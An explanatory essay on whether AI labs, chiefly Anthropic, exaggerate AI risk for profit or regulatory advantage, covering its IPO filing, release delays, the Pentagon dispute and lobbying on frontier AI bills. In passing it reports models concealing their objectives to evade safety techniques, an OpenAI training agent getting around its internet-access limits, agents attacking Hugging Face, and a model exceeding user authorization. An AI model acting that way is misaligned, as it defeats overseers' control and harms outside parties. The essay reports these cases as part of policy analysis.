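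The law affects how to read these sentences. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares and lose money can sue the company if its registration statement was false about something important, or misleading because of what it left out. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. If Anthropic had hidden a serious danger, and its shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $40 when the public found out, buyers of the 980 million shares sold could sue over losses of about $42 billion. An interview or blog post doesn't expose a company to liability on that scale.

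But the law mainly punishes companies for understating a danger, while the risk-hype accusation is that labs overstate it. If Anthropic exaggerated, the investors it frightened away bought no shares and have no grounds to sue, and those who did buy lost nothing from the danger being smaller than the company said. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of them. American regulators have tried to discourage this, and since 2020 they have required a short summary from any company whose list runs past 15 pages, about a sixth of the length of Anthropic's.

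So the word "existential" proves little. Specific admissions are better evidence, because a lawyer could not have copied them from another company's filing. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". Anthropic also wrote that the models do a growing share of its safety research, so a model with harmful aims could undermine the work meant to detect such aims. It doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident. Customers, regulators and future plaintiffs can all use such statements against the company.

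The State of AI predicted before the filing that lawyers would recast talk of catastrophe as business risk, since under securities law the worst thing that can happen to an investor is losing money. The prediction was largely right. In the passages that Boston 25 News quotes, Anthropic says repeatedly that frightening developments "could adversely affect our business". It also lists an accident at a rival lab as a risk, because the public might turn against the whole industry.

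In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, complains that the company plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. He says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats the problem of controlling AI as routine. If he is right, Anthropic used milder language with prospective investors than its chief executive uses with everyone else. That would be hard to reconcile with the theory that the warnings are meant to excite investors. It would fit the prediction that a strategic company adjusts its message to each audience, but cautious lawyers would produce the same difference.

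Companies face legal pressure not to overstate the power of their AI, however, because people who buy their shares could sue if the claims proved inflated. Mint reports that Anthropic's filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that Claude was responsible for more than 90 percent of the company's code by September. The filing is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic believes its models are powerful than that it believes they are dangerous.

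### The largest share sale on record

Investors were still eager to buy. On 18 November Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and raised $81.3 billion. Chip and cloud companies invested another $26 billion in a private sale. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that about half of the institutions that applied got no shares.

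| Date | Price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | 34% above |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 17% above |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | 1% below |
| 30 November, early trading | about $98.85 | 19% above |

Anthropic's share price fell below its $83 offer price on the fourth day of trading. Among the 12 largest American offerings since 2008, only Uber and Facebook had fallen below their offer prices sooner, according to *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session* (Ali, 2026). The explanations in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* are a wider fall in technology shares, doubts about future profits, and the number of new shares the market had to absorb, and nobody quoted there mentions extinction.

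The sale shows that a company can publish 93 pages of risks, including the end of humanity, and still have investors seek more shares than it is selling. Showing that the warnings helped would require knowing what investors would have paid without them. Ordinary business results are enough to explain the demand. Ali reports revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter, roughly twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Investors might pay a high price for that growth even if they had never heard a warning about AI.

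Investors' estimates before the sale don't settle the matter either. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October, a month after Coxon's resignation had put extinction in the news, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth as much as $2 trillion. They lowered their estimate to $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances later that month, and lowered it again when technology shares fell in November. The prospectus also became public in late October, so its warnings may have contributed to the first reduction, but the report attributes that reduction to the finances.

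The share price also reveals little about whether investors believed the warnings because a purely selfish investor has no need to price in extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) posed the question in its title two months before the sale. Suppose she can buy either a share or a bond, each of which will be worth $100 if humanity survives and nothing if it dies out. Raising the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 25 percent reduces the expected value of each by the same proportion, so it gives her no reason to prefer the bond. She should care about smaller disasters, such as an accident that leads to lawsuits or a ban, because those would ruin the share but not the bond. A high price for Anthropic's shares is therefore compatible with investors sincerely believing that AI may kill everyone, and also with their never having thought about it.

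### What delays and warnings have cost

In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei announced several delays. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company had also put off the first and largest stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company had postponed full internal use of a new model. Amodei said no accident had prompted the delay. Staff who moved to security work during the delay had found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems.

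Nobody has published what this cost, but Anthropic's growth gives a rough upper limit. Mowshowitz puts that growth at 45 percent in the third quarter. If it continued at that rate and depended entirely on new models, a company that fell six weeks behind would earn about 16 percent less at any given time, or $2.7 billion in a quarter with the same revenue as the last one. The true cost is probably much lower, because customers keep paying for existing models. It is still a real sacrifice for a company that had lost $567 million on its operations in that quarter and had promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, according to Ali.

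The delay counts in favor of sincerity more than the share sale does. Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and thought the whole industry had to act together. A month later, it had delayed a model with no sign that its rivals would do the same. A cynic can reply that Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the company received its investors' money. Amodei also thinks labs should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build better ones, so that AI doesn't improve itself faster than people can follow, but Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen. The company seems willing to give up something for its beliefs, though less than Amodei thinks the danger calls for.

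The shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay. That doesn't show that investors thought the delays were no serious loss, or that caution is good advertising, as a critic might conclude. It was only one morning's trading, and the stock had swung by far more than 8 percent in its first week.

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It paused work on its most capable models again in September, after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what its users had authorized. OpenAI thereby gave up a product it had meant to sell. But few businesses want an assistant that exceeds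 its instructions, so OpenAI might have held the model back even if its staff worried only about angry customers.

Altman has also reportedly postponed OpenAI's share offering. The Paypers says the company may now list as early as 2027, and its president, Greg Brockman, believes it would be ready by then. Investors grew more doubtful about AI spending throughout the autumn, which would give any company a reason to wait. Without access to OpenAI's internal discussions, it's impossible to know how much fear of AI contributed to the delay.

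Using danger to sell a product can also hurt a lab's reputation. In July 2026 Anthropic released an advertisement for Claude that showed burning houses and graveyards, including Arlington National Cemetery, while a voice asked who would hit the brakes "if we need to". It then turned more hopeful. This is the plainest example of a lab using danger to sell a product, since the company made it as an advertisement. It combines a grave threat with a trustworthy supplier, as the theory of profitable warnings predicts. It also seems to have gone badly. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Ad Is So Disturbing* reports that viewers called it creepy and that Altman wrote that he had taken it for satire. The video had 3.3 million views on X, but nobody has shown that it brought in customers.

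Speaking publicly about AI safety can also hurt a lab politically. Newsbeast, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic told investors its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff. Anthropic also said that influential politicians and regulators had already criticized it. Sacks's attacks on the company in 2025 show that some of this hostility was real.

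The warnings may also cost the labs money in court. The Center for AI Safety reported in November that AI companies were facing lawsuits over the loss of control of their systems. A company that has described a danger in detail in essays, and then in a federal filing, will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's fight with the American military began over how the government could use its models, not over the company's warnings about AI, though people sometimes count it among the harms those warnings have done to the company. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.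 The Department of War then labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a designation that treats a supplier as a threat to national security.

Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that some customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

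Jack Poulson, a journalist who left Google in protest over a censored search engine for China, suspects that the whole dispute was a marketing strategy aimed at people who dislike Trump. In *The Big Problem with Anthropic's 'AI Safety' Brand*, he told The American Conservative that Anthropic distinguishes itself from OpenAI mainly by its supposed ethics. Claude reportedly passed ChatGPT in app downloads in March, while the dispute was in the news. Poulson also sees the company's partnership with Palantir, which supplies data systems to armies and intelligence agencies, as a sign that its principles are flexible.

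The downloads benefited Anthropic and, if they lasted, may have made up for part of the lost government business. But the company could hardly have counted on them when it refused, and it was risking all its federal contracts and some private ones. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money over how people use its models. But it is no evidence either way about whether its leaders believe AI might exterminate humanity, since someone who thought extinction absurd could object just as strongly to mass surveillance.

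### The abandoned pledge and the MisAnthropic Statement

In February 2026, the same month as its quarrel with the Pentagon, Anthropic withdrew a promise that had been the best reason to take its warnings seriously. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe, whatever its competitors did. Under the new version, Anthropic would consider a pause only if it were well ahead of its rivals. It argued that a careful lab that stops alone hands the lead to careless ones.

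That argument may be correct, and a sincere company could accept it. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it had fewer customers and much less to lose by stopping. A promise to pause works as a costly signal only if the company keeps it when it becomes expensive, and Anthropic dropped this one in the year it prepared to sell shares. The delays of the following autumn show that Anthropic can still slow down when it chooses, whereas the old policy would have let outsiders say in advance when it had to.

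*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organized and published on 18 November, accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" even though the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

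About 80 people signed at first, and more than 1,000 had signed by 24 November. They agree on little else. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has campaigned for years against the race to build superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Nate Soares of MIRI signed too, as did Émile Torres, a philosopher who attacks the movement from which much of the safety field grew. Several signers had something to gain, because they run or helped to found companies that compete with Anthropic or benefit from open models. Geoffrey Irving, if anything, had more to lose, because the main funder of Resolution, which he co-founded, is Coefficient Giving, and some of its donors have money in Anthropic. His example counts somewhat against Hendrycks's complaint that safety groups are too afraid for their funding to criticize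 the company.

According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety based its case on three points: Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage, it dropped its pledge to pause, and it has tried to weaken safety bills. Anthropic's prospectus supports the first point, and its revised policy supports the second. Tegmark told The National that the company's leaders speak of extinction in public but are "pedal to the metal" in private. That contrast is slightly oversimplified, because the prospectus is public and contains both the warning and the sales pitch.

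This accusation differs from that of Ng and Andreessen, who thought the labs were exaggerating a danger. Tegmark and Soares think the danger is as bad as Anthropic says, and that a company that believed its own warnings would stop. If they are right, Anthropic's warnings are true, but it has profited from a reputation for caution that it doesn't deserve. Verdon presumably signed for other reasons. So many people could agree on the text because they could call Anthropic unsafe without having to say how large the danger is.

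Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, and it seems not to have answered the statement directly. On the first day of trading, with protesters outside the building, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". His essay of 30 November proposed slowing the practice that the signers had condemned, but they had already rejected his argument for doing it gradually. They disagree with his view that a lab can restrain a dangerous technology while building it, because they think the danger lies in building it.

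## What lobbying records show about regulation and incumbents

The MisAnthropic Statement accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken safety laws. David Sacks accuses the company of promoting laws so burdensome that smaller rivals can't survive them. Each accusation could be true of a different bill, but both are unlikely to be true of the same one. Outsiders can check this part of the risk-hype accusation more easily than most, because bills define whom they cover and companies often say publicly whether they support them.

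### Sacks's charge

In October 2025, Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, replied on X to a post by Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as saying that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". On a podcast that May, he had called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but said they had been hyped "to a level that there's simply no evidence for", according to a partisan article, Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

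The strongest form of his charge doesn't require anyone to lie. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how lawmakers who are anxious about a technology they know they don't understand seek advice from the dominant companies, which have their own interests. The likely result is a law that requires what those companies already do. Anthropic has had a published safety policy since 2023, and in 2025 it supported a California law that made large developers publish one. A rule like that costs Anthropic almost nothing, while a rival without a safety staff would have to hire one. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts harm from this kind of standard.

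Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Anthropic published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei pointed out that the California law, SB 53, was written to exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense. The second argument is weaker because most of those startups build products on Claude and don't train competing models. Anthropic could want them to prosper and still want to hold back the few startups that train their own.

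Sacks's claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the wave of state laws is hard to believe. The United States had about 600 AI bills in 2024 and enacted about 100 of them (Albergotti 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*). Anthropic did lobby Congress in 2025 against a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. But the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, a margin that one company's modest lobbying operation can't explain.

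### A "DMV for AI"

In June 2026 Amodei asked for much more than published policies. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) quotes him as writing that frontier models, "like airplanes", should have to pass technical tests, and that the government should block or reverse the release of those that fail.

Sacks attacked the idea in August as "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans wait in line for driving licenses. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks predicted models would sit in long queues for approval while China went ahead without waiting. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying the scheme "will become pure regulatory capture". Amodei had already written that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give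 smaller competitors an advantage.

The two halves of Sacks's objection are hard to reconcile. If the rules cover only the largest labs, only those labs wait in the queue, and their smaller rivals can release models in the meantime. A long wait would hurt Anthropic more than almost anyone. Sacks could answer that an agency may extend its reach once it exists. That worry is reasonable because Anthropic's own proposal would have an agency review at least annually which companies the rules cover.

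In September, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Sacks told the labs to "go ahead" without asking for permission, antitrust exemptions or a new regulator. If they did not slow down, he wrote in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed a training run and paused some releases, so by Sacks's test it did better than he expected. But his post had already given a selfish motive for slowing down too. It described a voluntary slowdown as good business, because customers dislike unpredictable models and damaging cyberattacks lead to lawsuits.

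### Licenses in Washington, lighter duties in Brussels

The best-known evidence for the capture theory is Altman's May 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, in which he said a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Critics tend to leave out that he also said he did not want to slow down small startups or open-source projects. But a license based on capability would apply to any startup that caught up with OpenAI.

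In Europe, OpenAI lobbied for lighter regulation. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had sent European officials a white paper in September 2022. The white paper argued that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, the category with the heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites the white paper as a recent example of regulatory capture, because it suggested a narrow interpretation of which general-purpose systems count as high-risk. The European Parliament's version of the law did not automatically classify such models as high-risk, though it gave them separate duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have been decisive.

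Someone could sincerely want licenses for powerful future machines and few restrictions on GPT-3. A company that cared only about profit might take the same position, since licensing machines nobody has built would not restrict what it sells today. Neither motive fully explains OpenAI's later conduct. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By then cheap Chinese models were increasing competition and models were becoming more capable, so he had more reason to want licenses, whether for protection from competitors or for safety. A simpler explanation is that the new administration disliked regulation and OpenAI adjusted.

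OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI rules in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that it came out a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) says the company wants regulation only at the federal level. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by then, so this position would leave OpenAI with few binding rules until Congress acted.

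### Whom the laws cover

American bills on frontier AI usually define large developers by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, by a dollar amount, or by both. The usual training threshold is 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching that threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. Better chips will lower this cost, but for now the training threshold alone excludes nearly every startup.

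| Law or proposal | Training threshold | Money threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ operations | training cost above $100 million | vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million for the main duties | law |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | 10²⁶ | computing costs above $100 million | replaced by the version below |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million | takes effect January 2027 |
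| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10²⁶ | similar to SB 53 | law |
| House draft, the Great American AI Act (2026) | 10²⁶ | revenue above $500 million | proposed |
| Anthropic's framework (2026) | 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion | proposed |

The state laws have similar requirements and thresholds. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the House draft with the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and finds the same main duties in all of them: a published safety framework, reports on new models and safety incidents, and whistleblower protection. Roll Call confirms the draft's $500 million revenue threshold.

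These thresholds are strong evidence against the claim that small rivals bear the cost. Amodei exaggerated a little when he said SB 53 exempts every company below $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations still has some lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but few companies that small can afford to train one.

Firms just above the revenue threshold have the most to complain about. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a lab with revenue of $510 million would pay about 4 percent of it. A lab of that size is a real competitor that Anthropic might like to slow down. But SB 53 mostly requires labs to write and publish documents, so the true cost is probably well below $20 million.

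SB 1047 was riskier for startups because it had no revenue threshold. A young company could have raised enough from investors to train a covered model before it sold anything. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection was nearly the opposite of Ng and Andreessen's complaint about regulation.

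Two more California bills involved auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private bodies chosen by the state certify AI models, and would have given the developer of a certified model a defense against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill divided developers by size, since certification under SB 813 was voluntary and AB 1405 applied to auditors. SB 813 could still have favored incumbents, because a big lab could easily pay for a certificate, while a startup without one would have faced the same lawsuits without that defense. Auditors would have gained from both bills, and critics suspected Hendrycks of a similar interest because of his stake in Gray Swan.

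### Which labs supported them

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI was likely to be covered by it. Anthropic, the lab that critics most often accuse of wanting strict rules, first asked for changes that would make the bill milder, such as barring the state from suing a developer before any harm had happened. Legislators adopted many of its suggestions, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain.

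Anthropic supported SB 53 more firmly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the company would have preferred federal rules but thought AI would keep advancing before Washington acted. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had accepted a similar European code or made a safety agreement with the federal government. That would have reduced the burden on the largest labs, the only companies the rules would have burdened much.

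New York's RAISE Act shows how a large company can cite harm to small ones when it criticizes a bill. In June 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the bill was too broad and that its fines could threaten smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that he had written it not to apply to them. Governor Kathy Hochul later had the bill rewritten to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. Concern for startups may have been sincere, but the changes also benefited the labs the law covered.

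None of this suggests that the industry wants heavy rules to keep competitors out. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. It adds that large firms have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. Anthropic is the partial exception because it has asked for binding rules, but those it has supported apply mainly to itself and a handful of companies of similar size.

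### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, proposed that large developers test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research in ways that make the other three worse. Independent evaluators would check the results. A government agency could punish a developer that skipped the evaluation, or whose models an evaluator found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict models already in use. The framework doesn't require developers to wait for approval, so Sacks's comparison with the DMV fits Amodei's airplane analogy better than it fits the written proposal.

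Four months later Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

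Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the bill would bar the government from intervening against a model that might kill only a few people. The bill's threshold is typical, however. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that all current American bills on the subject define catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The rival FRONTIER Act also uses 50 people and $1 billion, according to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026).

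The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft matters more than the figures. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both define catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material", but those definitions help determine what developers must plan for and report. In Anthropic's draft, the definition determines when the government may stop a model. A model that could help a terrorist make a virus might be very dangerous without anyone being able to prove that an attack was imminent. However, SB 53 gives California no power to block a model, so the draft would add a power that the best-known state law lacks.

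The draft is also narrower than Anthropic's public framework. Automated AI research, the fourth danger listed in the June framework, is not among the reported grounds for blocking a model. Anthropic tells investors that Claude's help in building the next Claude is a commercial advantage, so it has a business reason to leave automated research out. It may also have thought the danger was too hard to define in a statute.

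The largest difference between Anthropic's June position and the draft bill it reportedly pitched is over state law. In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override the states unless federal rules matched or exceeded the strongest measures in the company's framework. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. As reported, the bill seems not to meet Anthropic's condition. Replacing several sets of rules with one would save money mainly for companies that all the state laws cover, including Anthropic.

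Another provision would protect Anthropic from the government rather than from competitors, by forbidding any other federal agency or official to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to CNA, the federal government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, a few months after the Pentagon had banned it. A company with that experience would want a judge between itself and the administration, whether or not it worried about catastrophe.

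Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier labs had gone, though he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In November Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) linked the draft to the size thresholds in the June framework. If the draft keeps them, small developers would have no compliance costs under it either. This evidence supports critics who say Anthropic wants softer rules for itself more than those who say it wants to crush startups.

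Outsiders know these details only because someone gave Politico the text. Semafor reports that the labs have also been commenting on an unpublished safety bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Until those comments are released, outsiders cannot compare them with what the labs say in public.

### Chips for China

Anthropic's support for chip export controls fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than anything it has asked of American regulators. The controls limit sales of advanced American chips to China, which makes computing power scarcer for Chinese labs, some of which give away strong models that compete with Claude. They put no compliance duties on Anthropic. Amodei argued in his 2025 statement that the real danger to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips they can't make themselves". That December, Tarun Chhabra, the company's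 head of national security, gave a Senate subcommittee a statement on the same rivalry (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

Export controls would benefit Anthropic commercially, but there is also evidence that its support for them is sincere. Amodei wrote that the company had stopped selling its services to firms under Chinese control and had given up significant revenue by doing so. A company that only wanted to weaken Chinese labs would not have needed to do this. In May 2025 Albergotti reported that White House officials were angry with Anthropic, partly because one of its advisers had opposed a deal to supply American technology to Gulf states. Senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, who have no lab to protect, also support strict controls. The policy is also a poor example of risk-hype, because the case for it depends at least as much on rivalry with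 China as on fear of AI itself.

### Closed labs and open models

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Labs such as Anthropic keep their weights secret and charge for access. They can't charge as much when a free model is nearly as good, so they would gain from rules that made open models harder to release.

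A rule can put open models at a disadvantage without mentioning them. A company that keeps its model's weights secret can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but the publisher of an open model can do none of these things once people have copied it. If a law required large developers to be able to restrict models already in use, as Anthropic's framework would in extreme cases, a large company could comply only by keeping its weights secret or by being sure the model would never need restricting.

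This argument also points to a weakness in the test of who bears the cost, because a law can cost a company money even if it doesn't apply to that company. A startup that builds on a free model from Meta is far below every threshold in the table, but if the law stops Meta from releasing the model, the startup has to buy access from a closed lab.

According to Kahn, Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute widely, while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". Amodei had argued that open models only partly solve the problem of concentrated power, because training and running them still takes a lot of computing power. He said he wanted rules to "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks.

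Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, even if the model turns out to help people make biological weapons. This makes safety rules expensive for open developers and gives the public a reason to want such rules. A restriction on open models could therefore be both profitable for Anthropic and justified. Lobbying records can't settle how dangerous the models are, but they can show whether a bill is harsher on open models than it has to be. SB 1047 applied its shutdown duty only to copies the developer still controlled, which allowed companies to go on publishing weights. A closed lab trying to eliminate open competition would want to remove that exception. In its published framework, Anthropic neither includes such an exception nor argues against one, so its promise to leave room for open models is still vague.

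### What experts mean by capture

People who study regulatory capture in AI mostly worry about rules that are too weak. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

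| How companies influence policy | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts used "agenda-setting" to mean that companies spread arguments against regulation and steer discussion toward some problems and away from others. The second part resembles Calo's theory that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. This gives some support to the risk-hype accusation, but not to Sacks's version of it, because distraction leads to lighter rules.

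The counts show how many experts raised each concern, not how often companies succeed. Seventeen people are too few to represent the profession, and experts who already distrusted the industry may have been more willing to talk about capture. The interviews also took place before Anthropic wrote its own bill. Still, these experts worried more about labs persuading lawmakers to regulate too little than about labs frightening them into regulating too much, which is surprising if the second was the main danger. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* looks for lessons in the tobacco, drug and oil industries, and tobacco and oil companies are notorious for having played down the dangers of their products.

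### Money for and against regulation

Political spending leans the same way. Super PACs took sides on AI before the November 2026 congressional elections. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, advocates a single national approach and lighter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its funding at $125 million, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Meta planned another $65 million for two committees of its own that work on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

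Public First, the opposing network, supports candidates who want more oversight. Its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Leading the Future had about $1.56 for every dollar on Public First's side. If Meta's committees also favor lighter rules, adding their money brings the ratio to nearly $2.40 to $1.

Anthropic gave $40 million to support rules that would bind it, but that is a small sum for the company. At annual revenue of $65 billion, it takes in that much in about five and a half hours. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gifts on elections. Amodei gave $1 million himself. Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, though some of its lobbying has nothing to do with safety. Mother Jones found that it spent at least $90,000 in California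 to promote the building of data centers.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42 percent of it on a single New York race in which Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. One committee, funded mostly by Leading the Future, spent over $8 million to stop him, and he lost. The law had already passed in a form that OpenAI welcomed, so the spending looks more like a warning to other legislators than an attempt to change New York's rules.

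After that race the networks became more cautious, and Sledge calculates that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost. Public First called this a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Public First was not neutral, and candidates lose for many reasons.

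The networks' advertisements seldom focused on AI. Those quoted in the Los Angeles Times praised one candidate for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs, and another for having Trump's approval. Leading the Future had planned from the start to talk about whatever voters already cared about. If fear of AI were an easy way to win votes for regulation, the Anthropic-backed network would have had strong reason to build its advertising around that fear.

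## What private documents, early statements and resignations show

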